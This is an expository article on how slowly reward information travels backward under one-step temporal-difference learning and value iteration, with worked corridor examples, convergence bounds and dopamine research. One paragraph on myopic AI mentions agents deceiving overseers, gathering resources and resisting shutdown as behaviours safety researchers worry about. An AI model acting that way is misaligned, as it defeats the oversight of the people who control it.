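# How fast reward information travels backward in one-step temporal-difference learning

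## Values, one-step backups and the meanings of horizon

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Researchers call the program the agent and call everything it acts on the environment. The score often arrives long after the action that earned it. A chess program, for example, gets its score at the end of the game, perhaps thirty moves after the decisive move. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a family of methods for learning despite this delay. The agent estimates how good each situation is and corrects each estimate using those it makes shortly afterwards.

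Arthur Samuel's checkers program used an early form of temporal-difference (TD) learning in 1959. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave the methods their name and their first formal theory, and explained them with the example of a weather forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose he gives rain a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. Ordinary learning waits until Saturday and compares both forecasts with the actual weather. A TD method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made. The simplest version uses only the next estimate, so information about a distant reward travels back one step at a time.

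### States, rewards and values

Suppose an agent enters one end of a corridor of 101 squares. On every square it can step forward or back, but a step back from the entrance leaves it where it is. Stepping forward off the last square gives a reward of 1 and ends the walk, and every other step gives 0. Let d be the number of forward steps from a square to the last square, so d = 100 at the entrance and d = 0 at the last square.

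The state, s, is the square the agent is on. Its actions, a, are forward and back, and the reward, r, is the number it receives for a move. A transition is one move from a state s to the next state s′, together with its reward. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, such as always going forward or tossing a coin on every square. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and it depends only on s and a, not on how the agent reached s. In the corridor these probabilities are all 0 or 1. If the floor were slippery and the agent stayed put one time in five, a move would succeed with probability 0.8 and fail with probability 0.2.

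The return, G, adds up the rewards that follow a given moment, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to 1. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a mathematical trick that keeps an endless sum finite. An agent that starts at distance d and always walks forward makes d moves with no reward and then one with a reward of 1, so its return is γ^d.

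The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the expected return for an agent that starts in s and follows π. With γ = 0.99, the entrance has a value of 0.99^100, or about 0.37, if the agent always walks forward. If the agent instead chooses its direction by a coin toss on every square, the value is about one millionth, because it needs about ten thousand moves on average to leave by the far end.

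Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a first and follows π from then on. V* and Q* are the values under the best possible policy, which in the corridor is "always forward". An agent that has Q* needs nothing else to act well, because it can pick the action with the larger value. The two values can be close. Fifty squares from the end, with γ = 0.99, stepping forward is worth 0.605 and stepping back 0.593, since a step back adds only two moves to the trip.

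What makes one-step learning possible is a relation between neighbouring values, the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V^π(s) = E(r + γV^π(s′))

In words, the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that comes next. (E stands for the average over whatever the policy and the environment do at random.) For the best policy the equation takes a maximum over actions:

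V*(s) = max over a of ( R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) )

where R(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s and the sum runs over all possible next states. In the corridor this comes down to V*(d) = γV*(d − 1) for every square but the last, where V*(0) = 1. No equation in that list except the last one mentions the reward. The entrance gets its value of 0.37 only through the hundred squares between.

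### Three ways to use the Bellman equation

The most direct method turns the equation into an instruction. Value iteration starts with arbitrary estimates, usually zero, and replaces each of them:

V(s) ← max over a of ( R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) )

A backup replaces a state's estimate with a target built from the next reward and the next state's estimate. A sweep backs up every state once. The method bootstraps, meaning that it uses a current estimate in the target for another estimate. It needs the transition probabilities in advance and has to go through all the states. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, the computation per sweep grows with the number of actions and the square of the number of states, or just with the number of states if each one leads to only a few others.

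An agent that does not know the probabilities can let the environment draw the next state for it. This is one-step TD learning, or TD(0). After each transition it makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

where α, the step size, lies between 0 and 1. The difference in the brackets is the TD error. With α = 1 the update discards the old estimate and becomes a full backup from a single sample. With α = 0.1 it goes a tenth of the way.

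Suppose the current estimates in the slippery corridor are 0.9 for the last square and 0.5 for the one before it, with γ = 0.99. Value iteration weighs both possible results of trying to step forward and sets the new estimate for the earlier square to 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.81. The TD learner uses only the result that occurs on each attempt. If the agent gets through, the target is 0.89 and the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.54; if it slips, the target is 0.495 and the estimate hardly changes. Averaged over many visits, the updates move the estimate towards the same 0.81, but each one depends on a single random result, so α has to be small when the environment is noisy.

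TD(0) learns the value of whatever policy the agent is following. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, aims at the best policy directly:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Because of the maximum, the target assumes the best next action, whatever the agent actually does. If an agent chose its direction in the corridor by coin toss, Q-learning would still learn the value of walking straight to the end, while TD(0) would learn the value of moving at random. Kaelbling and colleagues call Q-learning "exploration insensitive" for this reason. The guarantee that Q-learning converges to the optimal values requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, with a step size that shrinks at a suitable rate.

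The third way does without bootstrapping. The agent waits until the episode is over (an episode is one complete run of a task, such as one walk down the corridor), works out the return G that actually followed each state, and puts G where the one-step target stood:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(G − V(s))

People call this the Monte Carlo method. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* compares it with TD on a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. His forecast for the whole trip rises to 40 minutes when he reaches his car in the rain, falls to 35 after a quick run on the highway, and returns to 40 when he gets stuck behind a slow truck. He gets home after 43 minutes. When he left the highway, he expected 15 more minutes, but the rest of the drive took 23. With a step size of one half, Monte Carlo raises the 15-minute estimate by 4 minutes once he is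 home. TD raises it by 2.5 minutes as soon as he is behind the truck, because 10 minutes have passed since he left the highway and he expects another 10.

Monte Carlo is more accurate for that day, but the truck may have been bad luck, and the full return includes all the bad luck in the rest of the journey. Bootstrapping also reuses what has already been learned. In the same chapter, the driver moves to a new office but enters the highway at the same place. He already knows well how long the drive takes from there, and a TD learner can immediately use that knowledge to estimate the time from the new starting point. Sutton also showed that a TD procedure can produce exactly the same weight changes as ordinary end-of-sequence learning while, in many cases, needing only 1/M of the memory and computing speed, where M is the length of the longest sequence.

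A short piece of algebra shows what the one-step method leaves out. Write δ for the TD error, with a subscript for the moment at which it occurs. As long as the estimates stay fixed during an episode,

G − V(s_t) = δ_t + γδ_{t+1} + γ²δ_{t+2} + …

The full error at a state is the discounted sum of the one-step errors from there to the end. Monte Carlo updates s_t with the whole sum, while TD(0) updates it with only δ_t and applies each later error to the state where it arose. In the corridor, with all estimates at zero, the only nonzero error on the first walk is at the last square, so TD(0) leaves the entrance's estimate unchanged until later updates have carried the reward information back to it.

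Other targets fall between the one-step target and the full return. An n-step return adds up n real rewards and then bootstraps, r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(s_{t+n}). A λ-return is a weighted average of the n-step returns for every n, with each weight λ times the previous one. Setting n = 1 or λ = 0 gives the one-step target, and λ = 1 gives the full return.

### Four meanings of "horizon"

The literature uses one word for several lengths, and most of the confusion about short-sighted learning comes from sliding between them. (There are more than four. Lecture slides from McGill University, *More on Temporal-Difference Learning*, also give the name "horizon" to the moment t + n at which an n-step return stops collecting rewards.)

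The environment determines the task length, H. Walking down the corridor takes at least 101 moves, whatever the algorithm.

The effective horizon belongs to the objective. It is 1/(1 − γ), which is also the sum of all the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, and, if γ is the probability of living another step, the average length of a life. A reward at that distance keeps a little over a third of its weight, close to 1/e, whatever the discount:

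| γ | Effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) | Weight γ^d at that distance | Distance at which the weight drops below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 44 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.37 | 459 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.37 | 4,603 steps |

The effective horizon is a time scale, and rewards beyond it still count. They make up more than a third of the total weight, and a large enough reward can matter from several horizons away.

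Changing the discount factor γ can change which action is best. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example of a small environment with three choices at the start. Over the next five steps, the choices yield total rewards of 6, 0 and 0, so an agent that counts only those steps should take the first. With γ = 0.9, the choices are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best, but with γ = 0.2 the first is best. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should take the third.

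The reach is the greatest distance from a reward at which the learned value, at a given moment in training, is at least half of its true value. Suppose γ is 0.99 and training in the corridor stops when the estimates are accurate up to d = 12 and still zero beyond. Then the reach is 12 and the effective horizon is 100. Fifty squares from the reward, moving forward and moving back both have an estimated value of zero, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them, although the objective gives the reward 60% of its full weight there.

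How far ahead an agent plans depends on how it picks its actions. An agent that takes the action with the larger of two Q values does not plan at all, but with accurate values it behaves as well as the most far-sighted planner. By contrast, a chess program may search many moves deep and then evaluate the positions it reaches only crudely. Planning can also make up for a short reach. If the agent with a reach of 12 could simulate 38 moves before each decision, it would find from fifty squares out that walking forward leads to a square with a value above zero, and it would set off in the right direction.

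### Which of the two sets the limit

The discount factor fixes how far ahead a fully trained value function extends. The convergence guarantees for TD(0) and Q-learning concern that end state and assume unlimited experience, but real training runs stop. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that TD(0) will arrive at the right answer eventually but "can take quite a while to do so". If a run stops before the values extend to the effective horizon, the amount of training limits how far ahead they extend. Otherwise, the discount sets the limit. Which of the two usually sets the limit depends on how fast the values extend during training and what slows them down.

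Some people who work on AI safety care about the answer because they want to build myopic AI systems, meaning systems indifferent to consequences beyond some time. Much of the behaviour they worry about, such as deceiving an overseer, gathering resources or resisting a shutdown, takes effort or carries risk now and benefits the agent only later. An agent that places no value on the later benefit has no reason to behave this way. If limited computing power by itself produced short-sighted value functions, developers would get some of this protection without trying, even with γ close to 1, but it could weaken as training runs grew longer. The protection would also be incomplete, because myopia can be a property of a training objective, a value function or an agent's reasoning. For example, a language model whose learned values reach only a few hundred tokens ahead may still write out a plan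 for next year.

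## How far a reward travels in one pass of updates

The corridor of 101 squares is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how fast values extend backward. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the agent repeatedly walks straight to the end. Each walk is one pass. The agent makes one TD(0) update after each move, so it updates the squares in the order it visits them. From here on, d also counts the rewarded move, so the last square has d = 1, the entrance has d = 101, and the true value of a square is γ^(d−1).

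### The first passes by hand

When α = 1, the first pass changes only the last square's estimate, setting V(1) to 1. On the second pass, the agent steps from d = 2 to d = 1, where the estimate is now 1, and sets V(2) to γ. But it updated d = 3 one move earlier, when V(2) was still zero, so V(3) stays at zero until the third pass.

After k passes, the k squares nearest the reward have exactly their true values and the others are still zero, so the entrance gets its value of 0.37 on pass 101. This delay comes only from the order of the updates, since the same updates made from the end of the corridor to the entrance would give every square its true value in a single pass.

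With α = 0.5, each update moves the estimate only halfway to its target. The table shows the estimates as fractions of their true values, so γ does not appear in the calculations.

| Pass | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.688 | 0.313 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.813 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.031 |

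Each entry is the average of the entry above it and the entry above and to the left. For d = 1, the reward, which counts as 1, takes the place of the upper-left entry. The first trace of the reward still moves back one square per pass, but it halves with every square (0.5, 0.25, 0.125). The half-way mark, 0.5, moves back only one square every two passes, reaching d = 1 on pass 1, d = 2 on pass 3 and d = 3 on pass 5.

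### The formula for any step size

Write f_k(d) for the fraction of its true value that the estimate at distance d has attained after k passes. The TD(0) update becomes

f_{k+1}(d) = (1 − α) f_k(d) + α f_k(d − 1)

with f_k(0) = 1 for the reward and f_0(d) = 0 for every square.

A game with a marker and a coin has the same arithmetic. The marker starts at the reward. On each pass a coin comes up heads with probability α, and on heads the marker moves one square towards the entrance. The marker can be at least d squares out after k + 1 passes in two ways: it was already that far and the coin came up tails, or it was at least d − 1 squares out and the coin came up heads. Adding up the two chances gives the equation above, with the same starting values. So f_k(d) equals the chance of at least d heads in k tosses, and

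V_k(d) = γ^(d−1) · Pr[Binomial(k, α) ≥ d]

where Binomial(k, α) is the number of heads. Nothing in the corridor is random; the coin is only a way of doing the sum.

The average number of heads is αk, and the chance of getting at least that many is about one half. The reach after k passes is therefore about αk, so a square at distance d has half its value after about d/α passes.

With α = 0.1 and d = 100, the estimate stays at exactly zero for 99 passes. On pass 100 it becomes 10^−100 of its true value, since all hundred tosses have to come up heads. Standard 32-bit arithmetic would round that to zero, with no noticeable effect later. By pass 500 the estimate is only about 2 × 10^−11 of the true value. It reaches a tenth of the true value by about pass 880, half by about pass 1,000, and nine tenths by about pass 1,125.

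The discount factor γ appears only in front, so it sets a square's final value but doesn't affect how many passes the square takes to get halfway there. A larger γ does lengthen the effective horizon, however. At α = 0.1, the reach takes about 1,000 passes to extend over the 100-step horizon of γ = 0.99 and about 10,000 passes to extend over the 1,000-step horizon of γ = 0.999.

The number of updates needed grows with the square of the distance, because a longer corridor needs more passes and each pass contains more updates. Bringing all 101 squares to at least half their final value takes about 1,010 passes of 101 updates each, or 102,000 updates. A corridor ten times as long takes about ten million. With the same step size α, Monte Carlo learning brings every square to a fraction 1 − (1 − α)^k of its final value after k walks, regardless of its distance from the reward. With α = 0.1, every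 square passes one half on the seventh walk.

The coin game also describes multi-step targets, which come in between. With an n-step return, heads moves the marker n squares, so the reach is about nαk. With a λ-return, each jump has a random length that averages 1/(1 − λ) squares, as long as the estimates stay fixed during a walk. The reach is then about αk/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the square at d = 100 gets half its value after a little over 100 passes, compared with 1,000 for one-step TD.

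### When the step size changes

The argument also holds if the coin changes from pass to pass. If the step size on pass j is α_j, the expected number of heads after k passes is α₁ + α₂ + … + α_k, so the reach is about the sum of the step sizes.

By this rule, a reward travels back very slowly under a popular choice of step size, α = 1/j on the j-th visit to a state. This choice makes the estimate the plain average of all the targets so far, and it satisfies the conditions under which TD learning converges. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k grows only like ln k + 0.58, so each further square multiplies the number of passes needed by e, about 2.7. A square at d = 10 gets half its value after roughly 9,000 passes, one at d = 20 after about 200 million, and one at d = 100 after around 10^43. Learning is this slow because each square's estimate averages all its past targets, and most of those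 were computed when the next square's estimate was close to zero.

Slightly larger step sizes avoid the problem. With α = 1/j^0.6, the sum of the step sizes grows like a power of k, and d = 20 takes about 220 passes. A constant α of 0.1 takes about 200. In *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved the corresponding result for Q-learning in general. The convergence time is polynomial in the effective horizon with step sizes 1/t^ω, for ω between 1/2 and 1, but exponential with 1/t. They also gave a simple example in which 1/t does take exponentially long. In a corridor with no randomness, α = 1 throughout is best, and smaller step sizes are needed only when the targets are noisy.

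### Does a delayed reward need exponentially many updates?

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) make a much stronger claim about delay in *RUDDER*. For delayed rewards, they write, TD "requires exponentially many updates to correct the bias", where the exponent is the number of steps of delay. The bias is the error that comes from bootstrapping off estimates that are still wrong. To avoid this bias, their method trains a neural network to predict the return from a whole sequence of states and actions, then moves the reward back to the earlier actions at which the prediction changed. If the reward is redistributed perfectly, the expected future reward is zero, and values can be learned by averaging immediate rewards.

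If the claim held for TD learning in general, carrying reward information back even a few dozen steps would be impractical. The support for the claim is Theorem A8 in the appendix, which assumes that all estimates start at zero, the only reward comes at the end of the episode, and the step size α is below 1. Under these assumptions, the state i steps before the last one receives its first nonzero update no earlier than episode i (counting from zero), and the size of that update is α^(i+1) times the first episode's reward.

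For the corridor, this agrees with the formula. When k = d, the only possibility is that every toss comes up heads, which has probability α^d. The theorem is correct about the first update.

An exponentially small first update implies "exponentially many updates" only if later updates stay about as small, and they do not. At distance 100 with α = 0.1, the first update is 10^−100 of the true value and the second is already 90 times larger. The updates keep growing until around pass 1,000, when each one adds about 0.4% of the true value. The theorem's proof covers only the first update. On a fixed path with a fixed step size, the correct total is d/α passes, even though the first update is exponentially small.

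Arjona-Medina and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Beleznay, Gróbler and Szepesvári for two results. Q-learning is exponentially slow when the i-th update uses step size 1/i, and TD is "superquadratic" when the step size is fixed and the agent always travels along the same sequence of states. Both results hold in the corridor. In the first case, the learning time grows by a factor of e per square. In the second, the number of single updates grows like d²/α, plus a smaller term for the squares that lag behind the average. On a fixed path, then, the exponential slowness comes from the shrinking step size and not from the delay alone.

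They respond to the fixed-path result by saying that they consider the general case, in which the agent follows random sequences of states because the environment is random or because the agent explores. But their proof doesn't use this randomness. The state it follows receives a contribution on every episode, which is the fixed-path case.

One-step TD needs exponentially many episodes in some random environments. One example is a building in which every room has two doors, the agent picks one at random, and routes that split never rejoin. Every route ends with a reward of 1 after twenty doors. An earlier room's estimate can rise only when the agent moves from it to a room that already has a nonzero estimate, so the agent has to return to rooms near the end. But there are about half a million last rooms, and the agent rarely visits the same one twice. The number of episodes before any value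 reaches the starting room therefore grows exponentially with the number of doors. Monte Carlo learning gives the starting room its first correct return after one episode.

The building is hard to learn because its states almost never recur. A twenty-step delay would be no trouble if they did. Even-Dar and Mansour's polynomial result also covers random transitions, provided that the agent tries every action in every state often enough. A learner that keeps a separate estimate for each of a million rooms would struggle in all but the first few, whatever targets it used.

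The second half of the theorem concerns eligibility traces, the usual way of computing λ-returns step by step. The agent keeps a decaying memory of the states it has visited, and each TD error updates all of them in proportion to that memory. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the share reaching a state k steps back is (γλ)^k, which again shrinks exponentially with distance. With λ = 0.9, the first walk gives the square at d = 100 about three millionths of its value. But the exponential decay describes a single trace on a single walk. The marker's jumps add up over many walks, and the square has half its value after a little over a hundred walks.

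### Slips, loops and a changing route

Random transitions don't necessarily reduce how far a reward travels in each pass. In the slippery corridor, the agent stays put one time in five. If γ is 1, an update after a slip compares the square's estimate with itself and leaves it unchanged. Each walk still contains exactly one successful step from every square, so in this case the formula holds for every pass, though a pass takes a quarter more moves on average.

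Reward information takes many more sweeps to spread when the agent chooses its direction by coin toss. A full backup of a square then gives half the weight to the neighbour on the reward's side and half to the neighbour on the far side, whose estimate reflects less of the reward. With γ = 1 and estimates that start at zero, the value after k sweeps equals the probability that the agent gets out within k moves. Getting out from the entrance takes about ten thousand moves on average, so the entrance needs thousands of sweeps to reach half its final value, compared with 101 under "always forward". The number of sweeps needed depends on the number of moves the policy typically makes before the reward, which can be far larger than the number of squares.

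Loops also make the speed depend on the discount factor. A single square that leads back to itself and gives a reward of 1 on every move has a true value of 100 when γ = 0.99. Each update closes a fraction α(1 − γ) of the remaining gap, because the target contains the square's own underestimate. With α = 0.1 that is a thousandth of the gap per update, so the estimate reaches half the true value after about 690 updates. With γ = 0.999 it takes ten times as many.

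With α = 1/j, the gap shrinks like j^−(1−γ), so with γ = 0.99, closing half of it takes about 10^30 updates. In *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, Szepesvári (1997) derived a similar bound for Q-learning when γ is close to 1, with R(1 − γ) in place of 1 − γ. R is how often the agent tries the least frequent state-action pair divided by how often it tries the most frequent one. If the agent tries the least frequent pair a tenth as often as the most frequent, the exponent is a tenth as large and the guarantee is much weaker.

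An agent that acts on its own estimates also determines which squares get updated. Before any reward information arrives, all its options look equal and it wanders, so its early episodes in the corridor may take ten thousand moves. But wandering can also let the information travel back several squares in a single episode, because the agent steps back and forth over the same squares. Once the information has reached the entrance, the agent walks straight to the end in 101 moves and updates each square once per episode.

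A small reward near the entrance can instead slow or stop the spread of value from a larger, more distant one. Suppose the small reward is in a side room two moves from the entrance, and the large one is still at the end of the corridor. The agent learns the side room's value within a few dozen walks and, if it prefers the larger estimate, starts going there. The corridor's estimates then change only on occasional exploratory walks. If one walk in ten goes down the corridor, the reach there advances by α/10 per walk on average, and if the agent never explores, the reach stops advancing. The sum of step sizes still gives the reach, provided it includes only the updates made along the route.

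Deep Q-learning also separates updates from walks by replaying stored transitions in random order and computing its targets with a delayed copy of the network.

### Dopamine in mice and rats

Neuroscientists have looked for the same backward movement in animals. Dopamine neurons respond strongly to an unexpected reward. When a cue regularly precedes the reward, the response to the cue grows and the response to the reward declines. A widely held theory is that the activity of these neurons signals a TD error. If an animal's brain learns the way TD(0) does, with the wait between cue and reward divided into many short states, the error should move gradually from the reward back to the cue over many trials.

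The corridor suggests why this is hard to observe. On pass k + 1, the TD error at distance d is γ^(d−1) times the chance of exactly d − 1 heads in k tosses. These errors form a bump that moves back by α squares per pass and flattens as it goes. With α = 0.1, its peak is 13% of the discounted reward after 100 passes and 4% after 1,000. Averaging over trials blurs the signal further, because its position changes from trial to trial. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, showed in a related case that averaging prediction errors that change from trial to trial should produce an apparent ramp in dopamine activity, whose size depends on the learning rate. Others had interpreted such a ramp as a signal of uncertainty.

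For years experimenters did not find the shift. Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022), in *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses*, then reported it in mice, both in the activity of dopamine cells and in dopamine release in the ventral striatum, a major target of these cells. In an earlier preprint, *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020) taught previously untrained mice that an odour meant water, with a longer wait between the two than in their previous study. The peak of the dopamine signal during the wait moved earlier in every animal, by about 4 milliseconds per trial on average. It moved faster in well-trained mice learning a new meaning for a familiar odour.

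Simulations in the preprint suggest that the slow fluorescent sensors helped reveal the shift by adding up a small, spread-out bump over time. The same simulated sensor produced no shift when the underlying model learned by Monte Carlo updates, so the sensor probably did not create the effect. The preprint also points out that some versions of TD learning predict no gradual shift, so earlier failures to find one had not ruled out the theory.

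The dispute is about whether dopamine signals a TD error at all. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals look back from a reward to find the cues that precede it more often than chance, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. Their model does not divide the wait into states, so it predicts no shift. They compared it with TD in eleven tests. In one, mice that had never tasted sucrose received drops of it at random times. TD predicts that the dopamine response to the drops should decline slightly as the mice come to expect sucrose in that setting, but it rose. In another, they lengthened the wait after a learned cue from 3 to 9 seconds. The mice adjusted their licking to the new delay. Discounting should have reduced the dopamine response to the cue, but the response did not change significantly.

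In The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, a researcher whose group had earlier tested TD errors in virtual reality replied to Jeong and colleagues. The main objection was that they had compared their model only with simple versions of TD, which is a broad class. The researcher also cited the group's own experiment, in which teleporting a mouse closer to a reward briefly raised dopamine and teleporting it away briefly lowered it. A signal of changes in value should behave this way, and according to the researcher, Jeong and colleagues' model does not reproduce the result. The researcher conceded that no model so far explains all the observations.

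Simple TD models have trouble with the timing of dopamine responses in two studies. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* reports that in the ventral striatum of mice, the response to a predicted reward fell within a single session, while the response to the cue took weeks to develop. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, cue responses rose steadily over hundreds of trials and reward responses did not fall significantly. Evidence more consistent with TD learning comes from *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025), in which direct stimulation of dopamine fibres replaced the reward, and features of a TD error, including a response to the cue, gradually appeared.

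The gradual shift is therefore evidence for some step-by-step process in the brain, but weaker evidence that this process is the only one. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) describes rats that foraged in a maze with changing rewards. Dopamine rose as they ran towards a reward, in proportion to the value of each place, and these values changed in two ways. Some spread progressively along the paths the rats had taken, as in TD learning. Others changed throughout the maze by inference from an internal model, so the value at the far end of a path could reach its start without the rat running the path again.

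## How many sweeps value iteration needs

Value iteration uses known transition probabilities to update every state in each sweep, without taking a step in the environment. Partial backups, noisy samples and awkward visiting orders therefore don't slow it down, but each sweep still moves reward information back by only one transition.

### What k sweeps compute

If all estimates start at zero, the first sweep computes the largest expected immediate reward available from each state, which is the best the agent can do with one move left. The second sweep computes the best it can do with two moves left, by choosing the action that maximizes the expected sum of the immediate reward and γ times the best one-move result from the next state. In general, V_k(s), the estimate after k sweeps, is the largest expected discounted reward the agent can collect from s in k moves. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling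 (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, also describe the algorithm as solving a one-stage problem, then a two-stage problem, and so on.

After k sweeps, the values are therefore correct for an agent that stops after k moves, and rewards from move k + 1 onwards don't count. Suppose the corridor has a side door at the entrance that gives a reward of 0.01 and ends the walk. With γ = 0.99, walking to the far end is worth 0.37. But after 50 sweeps the estimate for stepping forward from the entrance is still zero, so an agent that picks the larger estimate takes the side door. It starts to prefer the corridor only after sweep 100, however large the reward at the end.

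If the estimates do not start at zero, the starting values act like an extra reward after the agent's last move. V_k is then the best achievable sum of the discounted rewards over k moves and γ^k times the starting value of the state where the agent ends up.

### Each sweep shrinks the worst error by γ

The standard convergence proof starts with any two tables of estimates, U and V, whose largest difference in any state is e. For a given state and action, the backup targets computed from the two tables contain the same reward, so they differ only by γ times a weighted average of the differences between U and V, which is at most γe. The backup then takes the largest target over all actions. Because no target differs by more than γe, the two maxima also differ by at most γe. So after one sweep the tables differ by at most γe in any state.

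Now let V be V*, the table of optimal values. A sweep leaves V* unchanged because V* satisfies the Bellman equation. Each sweep therefore multiplies the largest error in U by at most γ, so after k sweeps that error is at most γ^k times its initial value.

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, every true value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Starting from zero, the error after k sweeps is at most γ^k/(1 − γ), which falls below a tolerance ε once

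k ≥ ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / ln(1/γ)

The k-step interpretation gives the same bound, because the rewards that V_k leaves out add up to at most γ^k + γ^(k+1) + … = γ^k/(1 − γ).

No better bound holds for all environments. In the looping square, which gives a reward of 1 on every move, the estimate after k sweeps is exactly 1 − γ^k times the true value. The table gives the number of sweeps for that state, and its second column is also the general guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1.

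| γ | Error below 0.01 | Error below 1% of the true value | Half the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 44 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 917 | 459 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 11,508 | 4,603 | 693 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, the number of sweeps needed is about 7 effective horizons for γ = 0.9 and about 12 for γ = 0.999. The multiple grows because the values get larger, which makes a fixed tolerance relatively stricter.

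Value iteration cannot compute the value error, because V* is unknown. It can compute the Bellman residual, the change that the next sweep makes, but this can be small when the error is large. In the looping state with γ = 0.99, a sweep that raises the estimate by 0.01 leaves an error of 0.99. Littman and colleagues give a safe stopping rule. If the largest change in a sweep is below ε(1 − γ)/(2γ), the resulting policy is within ε of optimal. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that means stopping when no estimate changes by more than about 0.00005.

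These guarantees apply when the transition probabilities are known. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the guarantees for learning from sampled transitions are much weaker, and that the error does not shrink by a constant factor per update.

### A lump sum or endless instalments

An agent can act well before its value estimates are accurate, because it only needs the best action to have the largest estimate. This often happens within a few sweeps, but Littman and colleagues constructed a family of problems in which it takes many.

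The agent makes a single choice at the start. It can pay a lump sum of γ²/(1 − γ) and never pay again, or it can pay nothing now and 1 on every later move. The discounted instalments add up to γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), so the lump sum is cheaper by γ. With γ = 0.99, the lump sum is 98.01 and the instalments total 99.

After n sweeps from zero, value iteration has counted only n of the instalments, which cost γ(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ). The greedy policy, which picks the action with the best current estimate, chooses the instalments until their estimated cost reaches the lump sum. This happens when γ^n falls to 1 − γ, or when

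n ≥ ln(1/(1 − γ)) / ln(1/γ)

To guarantee that its maximum error is at most 1 − γ times the initial error, value iteration needs 22 sweeps for γ = 0.9, 459 for γ = 0.99 and 6,905 for γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, the count grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) · log(1/(1 − γ)), faster than the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

The delay arises only because the agent prefers the instalments until it has counted enough of them. With γ = 0.99, the wrong choice costs only about 1% more than the right one, and the percentage falls as γ rises, so most of the sweeps go into distinguishing two options that are almost equally good.

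### Optimal policies and nearly optimal ones

Feinberg and Huang (2013) give an extreme example in *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming*. The agent can collect a single reward of (1 − e^−M) · γ/(1 − γ) now, or nothing now and 1 on every later move. The later rewards are worth γ/(1 − γ) in total after discounting, so waiting is always better, but by a margin that shrinks exponentially as M grows. Value iteration keeps choosing the immediate reward until it has done M/ln(1/γ) sweeps. With γ = 0.9, that is 95 sweeps for M = 10 and 950 for M = 100, where the two options differ in value by about 3 × 10^−43.

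Because M can be arbitrarily large, no formula that contains only γ and the numbers of states and actions can bound the number of sweeps. Feinberg and Huang also gave the agent a list of immediate rewards to choose from, with M growing exponentially along the list, which makes the number of sweeps exponential in the number of actions. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if a polynomial in the size of the problem bounds its number of arithmetic operations, however many digits the numbers have. Value iteration is not strongly polynomial, even when γ is fixed. Littman and colleagues' upper bound is consistent with this, because it includes the number of bits needed to write down the rewards. The reward for M = 100 needs more than 40 digits to distinguish it from the stream.

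Policy iteration, the other classical algorithm, does not have this problem. It computes the exact values of its current policy by solving a system of linear equations, switches to any action that looks better under those values, and repeats. In Feinberg and Huang's example, one exact evaluation gives the stream its full value, and the next switch is correct for every M. Scherrer (2018), in *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, proved that the usual version stops with an optimal policy after at most about (m − n) · ln(1/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ) iterations, where n is the number of states and m the number of state-action pairs. This bound does not depend on precision. However, each iteration takes more computation, because solving the equations takes on the order of n³ operations, compared with at most about nm for a sweep.

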